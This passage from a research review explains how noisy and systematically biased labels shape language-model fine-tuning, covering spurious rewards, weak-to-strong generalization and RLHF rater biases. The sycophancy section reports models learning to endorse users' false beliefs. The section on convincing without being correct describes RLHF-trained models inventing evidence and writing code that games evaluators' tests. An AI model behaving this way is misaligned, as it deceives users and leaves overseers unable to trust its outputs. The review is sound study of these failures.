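When both shares equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor as in the classical rule. In theory, the model learns more slowly as J falls, stops learning when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative.

Several experiments fit this account. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions while training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under clean rewards. The model learned nothing when half the rewards were flipped.

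Other models were more fragile. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of its rewards, although J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping rewards for individual answers did more damage than flipping them for every answer to a question. Errors on 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3 to 5 percentage points. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence for robustness depends heavily on these models.

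More data doesn't always repair random errors. When training penalizes departures from the original model, noise can lower the model's final accuracy. In Li and Liu's formula, random errors multiply a response's reward advantage by a factor J but leave its initial disadvantage unchanged. Suppose the correct response starts 6.9 nats behind a more common one. If clean rewards add 10 nats, it finishes 3.1 nats ahead. If a fifth of the rewards are flipped, J is 0.6, so the rewards add only 6 nats and it finishes 0.9 nats behind, however long training continues. Random noise can therefore change which response training selects, unless the developers weaken the penalty to compensate.

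### Labelling again or labelling something new

Developers with noisy labellers often collect several labels for each example and keep the majority verdict. If single labels are wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. But the same money could buy single labels for three different examples. The table compares the two options using the evidence formula, assuming that every example is distinguishing and that labellers err independently.

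| Error rate of one label | Error rate of a majority of three | Nats from one example with a majority label | Nats from three examples with one label each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At a 40% error rate, the figures before rounding are 0.18 for the majority verdict and 0.24 for single labels, so single labels provide more information in every row. The majority verdict loses information because it treats a split vote like a unanimous one. At a 20% error rate, three matching labels provide 4.2 nats and a two-to-one split only 1.4. If the developers keep the vote counts, three labels for one distinguishing example provide the same 2.5 nats on average as one label for each of three such examples.

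Spreading the labels over more snippets also helps when nobody knows which snippets are distinguishing. If one snippet in ten is distinguishing, 27 random snippets with one label each have a 6% chance of including none, compared with 39% for nine random snippets with three labels each.

Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proved a related result in *Don't Label Twice* (2024). With a fixed number of noisy labels, collecting one label each for more examples is a better way to find out which of two binary classifiers is more accurate than collecting several labels per example and taking the majority. The theorem is about evaluating existing classifiers, but it carries over to an idealized choice between two latent concepts, since each concept is in effect a classifier and the labels are used to find the more accurate one. It does not cover a network that must learn a new distinction from the labels,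 or one that memorizes the wrong labels.

Relabelling can be the better choice for networks like these. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled noise to MNIST and let the learner use its labelling budget either on new images or on further labels for old ones. Relabelling became more valuable as the noise increased, because the classifiers deteriorated when too many labels were wrong. The researchers also suggest starting with few labels per example and collecting more as training goes on.

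Relabelling is also better when examples are expensive. A security team may need hours to plant a realistic flaw in working code, while a reviewer needs only minutes to label it. At a 20% error rate, taking the majority of three labels gives more evidence for the same money than buying one label each on new examples, once preparing an example costs more than about 90% of the price of a label. If the developers keep the vote counts, repeated labels give more evidence for the money whenever preparation costs anything. This calculation covers only the choice between two known concepts. New examples can also reveal competing concepts that nobody had thought of, which more labels on old examples can't do.

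### Rewards assigned by coin flip

Random rewards can improve a model's mathematics, even though binary labels carry no information at an error rate of 50%. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that a random number generator assigned. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500. Random rewards raised this by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a particular wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points.

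Random rewards did not help models from other families, Llama and OLMo2, whose accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Even for Qwen, the gains from rewards other than correct ones were much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended. The changes there ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the improvement to a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training with random rewards, the share with code rose to about 96%. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, this shift alone would have produced roughly half of the gain. The researchers also brought out the habit without any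 training by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points.

It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen a habit, since they push it up as often as down. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how much one round of updates can raise the probability of a piece of text, usually to 20% above its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of text with a probability of 85%, which can never reach its limit of 102%. Less likely text can reach its limit, so the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel, and the difference favours whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards produced no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance.

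Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this explanation. In their runs with the same model, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of the text. They also saw gains in QwQ-32B and in a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers, but not in weaker models or on harder problems. They argue that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

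Wu and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the model had already seen the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a set of problems published later, neither model could do this for any problem. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains to a switch from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, "recall the published answer" competes with "solve the problem" as the concept that training selects. The two give the same results on MATH-500 but can be told apart on the new problems, which have no published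 answers to recall.

Part of the improvement may also come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the usual chat format sharply reduced the untrained model's accuracy, so training may largely have restored the lost accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

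But contamination cannot account for every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive versions of OLMo-2 on newly generated word problems. For the version from the end of ordinary pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 80 points on average and random rewards by only 4. After pretraining, OLMo-2's developers had trained it further on a smaller, curated set of texts. For one version from early in that stage, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 27 points, and four of the eight runs finished between 59% and 78%. But across twelve versions from the same stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 27, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three.

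In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model must already have been able to do much of the arithmetic, and the instruction was enough to bring out that behaviour, which training then strengthened. The researchers acknowledge that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way to produce answers it could already reach.

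These results support the view that training can elicit an ability without teaching it, but they don't show that accurate labels are unnecessary. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Training would proceed the same way if the developers changed their definition of "correct" from what is true to what a labeller would say, so random rewards cannot favour the target concept over the human simulator. Any gain depends on luck and on what the model already tends to do.

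Shao and colleagues also tested a model whose existing habit was a bad one. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, wrote code in 92% of its answers, although it scored 40% with code and 62% in words. Correct rewards made it use code less and improved its accuracy. So did rewards based on the model's own most common answer, which is often right. Random rewards did not reduce its use of code.

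Random class labels would have a different effect from random rewards. A reward strengthens or weakens an answer the model wrote, so the model's existing abilities determine what can be strengthened. In supervised fine-tuning, the labels specify the output. If a coin flip decides whether each snippet is labeled "secure" or "insecure", the predictions that best fit the data are 50% for every snippet, which erases the distinction the developers wanted to elicit.

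In either kind of training, a rise in accuracy after fine-tuning on noisy data is weak evidence that the data supplied the right concept. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also report results with random rewards and test on problems published after the model's training data ended. For class labels, the equivalent check is to train a second copy of the model on the same examples with shuffled labels. If that copy improves as much, the labels did not cause the gain.

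## Systematic errors: when the model learns to predict the labeller

Training a second copy on shuffled labels can show whether the original labels caused an improvement, but not what the model learned from them. If labellers keep making the same kind of mistake, a model can improve by learning either what is true or what the labellers would say.

### Two ways to fit the same labels

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in a report on eliciting latent knowledge. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. To predict what the cameras will show, the AI has to represent what is happening in the vault. Its developers want to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They have people watch footage from many cases and answer that question, then train a "reporter", an extra part of the model, to give the same answers.

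Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" reads the diamond's location from the AI's own representation of the room. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. They give the same answers whenever the footage is reliable. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator reports a theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

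More labels of the same kind don't favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If no thief fools the cameras in the training cases, the labels are all accurate but fit both equally well, so the outcome depends on prior support. If a few thieves do fool the cameras, the labellers mark those cases "safe", and each of these labels favours the human simulator.

Prior support could favour either reporter. A language model learns a great deal in pretraining about what people say, which favours the human simulator. But the direct translator needs one less step, because it doesn't have to predict what a person would conclude.

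Better labellers change the competing concept as well as the labels. Suppose experts inspect the vault in person before they label the footage. Their labels are evidence against the concept "what a person watching the footage would say", but they perfectly fit "what an expert who inspected the vault would say". A model that learned this second concept would be wrong only where the experts are wrong, so careful labelling still reduces the harm. But labels based on human judgment can never fit the truth better than they fit an exact prediction of that judgment. This limit doesn't apply to labels for planted flaws, because they don't depend on human judgment.

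### Equal accuracy, different errors

In December 2023, OpenAI published experiments that tested how much the pattern of errors matters. The basic method uses a small model in place of a fallible person. The researchers fine-tuned the small model, called the supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset, and used its predictions as weak labels for the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels. To estimate the best the student could have done, they fine-tuned another copy of it on correct labels and called its accuracy the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three:

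PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has closed half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. EleutherAI, a research group that ran follow-up experiments, points out that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Researchers measure PGR on new examples, so such a student would be reproducing the supervisor's errors there, which is different from memorizing individual training examples. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student not fitting the weak labels too well.

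OpenAI's researchers first designed a test in which the student could imitate its supervisor perfectly. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations on a set of science questions and trained linear probes on them to judge the answers. The supervisor probe could use only the first part of each list of activations. The student probe could use more of the list, so it could reproduce all of the supervisor's labels by ignoring the extra numbers. The supervisor learned from 10,000 correct labels and then labelled 13,000 more examples for the student. Students trained this way were not substantially more accurate than their supervisors. On new questions, they agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned the supervisors' mistakes.

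The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. Training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, although the same labels contained both.

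Another set of experiments used full fine-tuning. For each dataset, the researchers made six sets of labels with the same number of errors, varying only which labels were wrong.

| Which labels were wrong | What a student would need to predict the errors |
|---|---|
| Those the small model got wrong | The small model's weaknesses |
| A random selection | Nothing in the input would help |
| Those for the longest prompts | The length of the text |
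| Those for the shortest prompts | The length of the text |
| Those the ceiling model was least sure about | A sense of which questions are hard |
| Those the ceiling model got right with most confidence | A sense of which questions are easy |

The PGR varied widely across the six, even though the labels were equally accurate. When the errors came from the small model, students often generalized well at first and later began to copy them. Students copied errors much faster when the errors fell on the longest prompts, since text length is an easy rule to learn. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. The researchers caution that it is easy to choose a pattern of errors that gives good results, and that random errors are a poor model of human ones.

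In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying effortless by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked the student what it thought. The average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. The students had the same pretrained knowledge, but almost none of it affected their answers. Reviewers don't write their verdicts into the code they review, so this test exaggerates the problem. But a model that can accurately predict a reviewer's verdict has much the same information in its activations.

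### How much students copied in ordinary training

OpenAI's main experiments used the small models' natural errors. The experiments covered chess puzzles, predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer, and 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On the language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even when the student was far larger than the supervisor, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. On chatbot preferences, it was usually about 10%.

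A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Actual students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they must have made some of the same mistakes as their supervisors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against correct labels often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. Since no examples had been repeated yet, the student was learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing repeated examples.

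Stopping at the right moment would have avoided much of the damage. On the language tasks, using correct labels to choose the stopping point gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. The researchers used test labels for this comparison, so they treat it as a measure of the damage and not as a usable method. A developer with a separate set of clean labels could choose the stopping point this way, if enough of those labels were for distinguishing examples.

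Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. This was surprising, because training pushed all the students towards the same labels and the larger ones had more capacity to fit those labels. The researchers suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data. That would be consistent with Demski's point that a strong model may have no concept that reproduces its supervisor's mistakes.

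Lower agreement with the supervisor did not always come with a higher PGR. On chess puzzles, both fell as students grew. PGR could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Training through two intermediate sizes, with each model labelling puzzles for the next, gave better results. This fits Demski's expectation that weak supervision works best across moderate gaps. Using intermediate models helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on chatbot preferences.

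Models train on enormous amounts of human writing, so future ones will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. But pretraining didn't specifically teach these students to predict a small model. OpenAI's researchers therefore warn that imitation may have been less of a problem in their experiments than it will be under human supervision.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" raises a second concern, that pretraining may have included questions much like those in the tests. It checks whether elicitation depends on this by using image models that had learned from pictures without class labels. An older classifier with an accuracy of 56.6% supplied the weak labels, and a simple probe trained on them using one of the image models reached 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 41.5%. Students can evidently improve on weak labels without having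 seen the classes named in pretraining. The test does not address the concern about models that are good at predicting people.

### The dispute over raters' errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of lethal problems in alignment includes human raters' mistakes. He describes these mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns faithfully from human feedback will learn them too. OpenAI's results led to an online dispute about whether the evidence supports him.

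A critic of Yudkowsky's claim pointed out that larger student models kept improving on labels from the same supervisor, and that Rolnick and colleagues had found networks robust even to biased noise. A defender replied that in Rolnick's experiments the right label was still at least as common as any wrong one. The danger arises when people choose the wrong label more often than the right one.

The defender also used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much of a student's error came from copying its supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor was right about 60% of the time, and the student disagreed with it in about one in ten of those cases, which adds 6 percentage points of error. The supervisor was wrong the other 40% of the time, and the student agreed with it in about 70% of those cases, which adds 28 points. On this estimate, copying accounted for 28 of the student's 34 points of error. The defender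 concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better accuracy.

The critic answered that larger students copied less, so the problem was shrinking as models improved. Another participant objected that the estimate had no baseline. Some questions are hard, and two models can make the same mistake on them even if both learn from perfect labels. The estimate instead assumes that a student trained on correct labels would correctly answer every question the supervisor got wrong. When student and supervisor are about the same size, they give very similar answers, and little of that similarity can come from copying.

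Suppose, as a baseline, that the same student would have scored 85% after training on correct labels. Then 15 of the 34 points of error would have remained anyway, and the weak labels would account for the other 19, which is more than half of the error but much less than the defender estimated. These figures are invented but realistic, since they imply a PGR of 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI reported for its smallest supervisor and largest student on the language tasks.

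The participant who raised the baseline objection still thought that the experiments where students could easily predict the errors and copied them heavily gave the best reason to doubt that the main results would carry over. Another participant expected that developers could usually stop training before accuracy fell, by finding the right stopping point on similar tasks with reliable labels. Progress might then level off, because stronger models would have to stop very early.

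Much of the disagreement depends on what human mistakes are like. The trend is encouraging if they resemble a small model's errors, which larger students had trouble copying, but greater capability may not help if they are as easy to predict as errors on long prompts. OpenAI's experiments can't settle this, because none of them varied human labellers' errors.

### Giving weight to the student's own answers

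OpenAI's researchers also looked for ways to reduce copying. Their most successful method on the language tasks, the auxiliary confidence loss, trains the student partly on the weak labels and partly on its own current answers. For each example, the training target is

(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The weak label is a probability, and the student's answer counts as 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Suppose the supervisor assigns a 90% probability that a snippet is insecure, but the student classifies it as secure. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%, so training would reinforce the student's answer instead of reversing it.

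In the experiments, α started at zero and rose steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, it passed 0.5 about 13% of the way through training, and from then on the target always fell on the same side as the student's own answer. The weak labels therefore had most influence early, before students tend to pick up the supervisor's errors, which may be why the method works.

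The researchers set the student's cut-off so that half of each batch counted as "yes", to stop the student from drifting towards the same answer for everything. This method requires a good estimate of how common each class is, and it is practical for yes-or-no labels but not for open-ended text.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It reduced agreement with the supervisor, mainly on examples the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct labels more often than the weak labels it had trained on. The confidence loss was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small, and it reduced performance on some datasets.

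The confidence loss strengthens whatever the student tends to answer, whether or not it is true. If early training has selected the human simulator, the loss would reinforce that selection. When the prompt stated the supervisor's verdict, the average PGR with the confidence loss was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. PGR varied a great deal, and the method still helped on several datasets.

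Simpler remedies helped less. The researchers added random noise to the weak labels, hoping to hide the pattern in the errors. Students reproduced the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. Standard techniques that keep a model's weights small or limit how far training can change them brought no significant improvement either.

The researchers also tried to make the target concept more prominent before the student saw any weak labels. On the chatbot task, they first trained students to predict the text of the replies, without any information about which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so part of the gain could have come from the text itself.

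### Which errors a student inherits

In 2024, Charikar and colleagues gave the central theoretical result on which of a supervisor's errors a student will learn. It is easiest to see for a linear probe that predicts a number, such as the probability that a snippet is insecure. Let e be the supervisor's error on each input, its prediction minus the truth. This error is the sum of e_in, a pattern that the student's features can reproduce, and e_out, the remainder, which no weighted sum of those features can predict.

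Suppose that the student has unlimited weakly labelled data and that its features can express the truth exactly. It then learns the truth plus e_in. The two parts of the error are perpendicular in the mathematical sense, so their squared sizes add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

supervisor's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's error = ‖e_in‖²

Each error here is a squared difference averaged over all inputs, so the student's gain over its supervisor is ‖e_out‖². This is also the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. They prove that, for a broader class of students, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. Developers can measure the misfit without correct labels because it only compares two sets of predictions.

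The result helps explain the probe experiments, although those used a slightly different training method. When the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, e_out was zero, so the student gained nothing. Random flips fall almost entirely into e_out when there is enough data, so the student filtered them out. With the mixed labels, it filtered out the added flips and inherited the other errors.

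The result is also compatible with larger students copying less. A student with more features inherits more errors only if the extra features help to predict the supervisor's mistakes. If they describe the task better but do little to predict a small model's mistakes, the student can become more accurate without imitating the supervisor more closely.

### Why accuracy is not enough to choose a supervisor

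When a student's features can't express the truth exactly, the misfit no longer equals the gain. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses this case and allows for several supervisors. A student trained on correct labels would still have some error, A. With weak labels, its error is A + ‖e_in‖², and its gain over the supervisor is ‖e_out‖² − A. If A is larger than ‖e_out‖², the student is worse than its supervisor.

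The simplest example compares two sets of supervisors that have the same average squared error of 5 but leave the student with errors of 3 and 6. These figures would arise, for instance, if A were 2 and the supervisors' errors had a large part of size 4 and a small part of size 1. The student's error would be 2 + 1 if it could reproduce only the small part, and 2 + 4 if it could reproduce only the large part.

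Picking the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake. Suppose one reviewer's labels have a squared error of 4, all of which the student can learn, and another's have a squared error of 9, of which the student can learn only 1. The second reviewer is the better teacher despite being less accurate. Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily many times worse than the best weighting, measured by how far the student's error exceeds A. They also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a student's gains depend both on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well the student and supervisor complement each other.

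Even unlimited unlabelled data can't always show which supervisor to use. In Li and Cai's demonstration, each input has three features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use only u and z. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, and another predicts −2u + z − v. The truth is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v.

One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. If the truth is ½u + v, its error is 3.25 and its student's is 4.25, so training on its labels does harm. If the truth is −½u − v, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so training helps. The inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the resulting students are identical in both cases, so without clean labels, any method of deciding whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The best weights for the supervisors also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8.

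A single correct label would show which of the two possible truths is right, because they have opposite signs on every input. Real problems are rarely this simple, but Li and Cai show that the missing information is often small. They call the clean labels that supply it "anchors". To find the best weights for m supervisors, developers need to estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has. The number of anchors needed to estimate each quantity depends on how noisy the anchors are and how precise the estimate must be. Developers who know exactly how the supervisors learned from the truth may have fewer quantities to estimate. In some cases, combining weak supervisors with a few anchors beats every method that uses the anchors alone.

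The analysis assumes that the student is a linear learner, meaning that training on a blend of two sets of labels gives the same result as training on each set separately and blending the two students. Some simple probes satisfy this if developers keep the training settings fixed, but ordinary fine-tuning of a language model does not, because it changes the features.

Those changes can be useful. On some of its language tasks, OpenAI found that linear probes trained with correct labels on the pretrained model's activations averaged 72% accuracy. When the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe averaged 78%. That was noticeably better than the answers of the model fine-tuned on weak labels, and closer to the 82% the model reached when fine-tuned on correct labels. The weak labels had made the true distinction easier to read from the activations, even though the model's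 outputs still repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. Clean labels could then pick out that distinction, but the experiment did not test how few would be enough.

Li and Cai draw their anchors at random, so few anchors would be distinguishing examples if the target concept and the human simulator rarely disagree. They also measure a student by its average error on inputs like the training data, and a student trained with the weighting that minimizes this error could still learn the human simulator.

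Comparing supervisors with one another won't reliably find distinguishing examples either. Li and Cai show that disagreements reveal only how the supervisors' errors differ, and any error they all share cancels out.

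## Human labels: shared mistakes and disagreement

Experiments with small models can only suggest what happens when people supply the labels. Most of the direct evidence on human labels comes from preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and labels one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these labels, then train an assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The target concept is usually something like "this reply is more accurate and helpful". Competing concepts include "this reply agrees with the user", "this reply sounds confident" and "this reply is longer".

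### What raters reward

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether raters encourage it, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair of replies by 23 features, and the researchers worked out which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although raters rewarded truthfulness too. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

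The same researchers also wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers per prompt chose between a reply that corrected the user and one that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

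Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separates agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies from different models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with valid claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The study used an AI grader for these judgments, which matched people's verdicts on about 92% of test items.

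These results are evidence against the idea that raters simply like flattery, but training could still select the wrong concept. When most users' claims are true, "agree with the user" and "say what is true" fit most of the same labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such a dataset can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement earns reward. The two concepts can be told apart when the user's claim is false, and datasets differ in which concept their labels favor in those cases.

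A confident tone misleads raters in a similar way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer assertively or hesitantly. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each reply, and the researchers checked 300 replies for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive replies. They also marked more factual errors in hesitant replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. A separate group rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the replies seemed. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

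Raters also favour some kinds of formatting and style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers often use to train reward models. When only one reply used lists, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A slight bias in the labels can become a strong one in the model. To test this, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote replies to make them longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or more jargon-heavy, and compared models' choices with the majority choice of three people. The models disagreed with the people in 39.4% of cases, and for jargon the reward models disagreed more than half the time. On average, the five features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's.

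*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows why more data wouldn't solve this. Even an ideal reward model, with unlimited comparisons and no sampling noise, scores agreement higher if raters prefer it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it. Standard reward-model training gives the endorsing reply a reward that is higher by the log-odds of that share, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Li and Liu's formula divides this difference by the penalty strength β, so if β is 0.1, the log-odds of agreeing rise by about 4.1 nats. A model that endorsed half of such beliefs before training would endorse 98% afterwards, and one that endorsed 5% would endorse 75%.

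The direction depends on average log-odds, so counting which reply wins more often can mislead. If raters favoured agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but rejected it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the reward would tip slightly towards correction.

Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Selecting replies by reward therefore makes a model more truthful on questions where corrections score higher.

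Developers can counter a known bias by adding examples that distinguish it from the intended concept. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the jargon-filled or flattering version loses, which reduced conflicts with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%. But a reward model often relies on several such features at once. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting for length is most likely to increase reliance on agreement and expressed confidence. The paper also cites work in which balancing the training data by length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had good reason to want a longer answer.

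### Convincing without being correct

Raters' weaknesses matter more once a model learns to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for such exploitation in two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

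The researchers trained the question-answering model with a reward model based on either people's verdicts on similar arguments or Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
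|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more answers, but the answers were barely more correct. With the first reward model, the evaluators were less accurate than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its answers, and it wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones.

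In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge how much the question-answering results show. They found that the reward models never received the passage, and that the model in training received only its opening, which in 86–88% of cases contained too little information to determine the answer. When they repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and revised prompts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators can't check everything either.

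A reward model that isn't given the passage provides almost no evidence about which answer is true, so training can only select "this argument sounds convincing". The experiment therefore demonstrates well what happens when labellers cannot check the facts, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. This criticism applies less to the programming result, although the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

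### Where disagreement comes from

The raters in these studies often made the same mistakes. When raters disagree, developers can at least see that something is wrong, but the right response depends on the cause. A rater may misread a reply or click the wrong button. Unclear instructions may lead raters to answer different questions. Or raters may understand the question the same way but have different concepts of what makes a reply good. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats such slips and unclear instructions as noise that developers can reduce by correcting mistakes and improving the task. It treats differences in personal belief as signal worth recording.

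Three checks help to tell these causes apart. A shared mistake passes all of them.

| Cause | The same rater labels the item again | Developers clarify the instructions | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | A wrong label usually changes | Disagreement changes little | Different raters each time |
| Unclear instructions | The label may or may not change | Disagreement falls | Raters who read the instructions differently |
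| Different concepts | The label stays the same | Disagreement remains, unless the instructions impose one concept | The same groups each time |
| A shared mistake | The label stays the same | There is no disagreement to reduce | Nobody |

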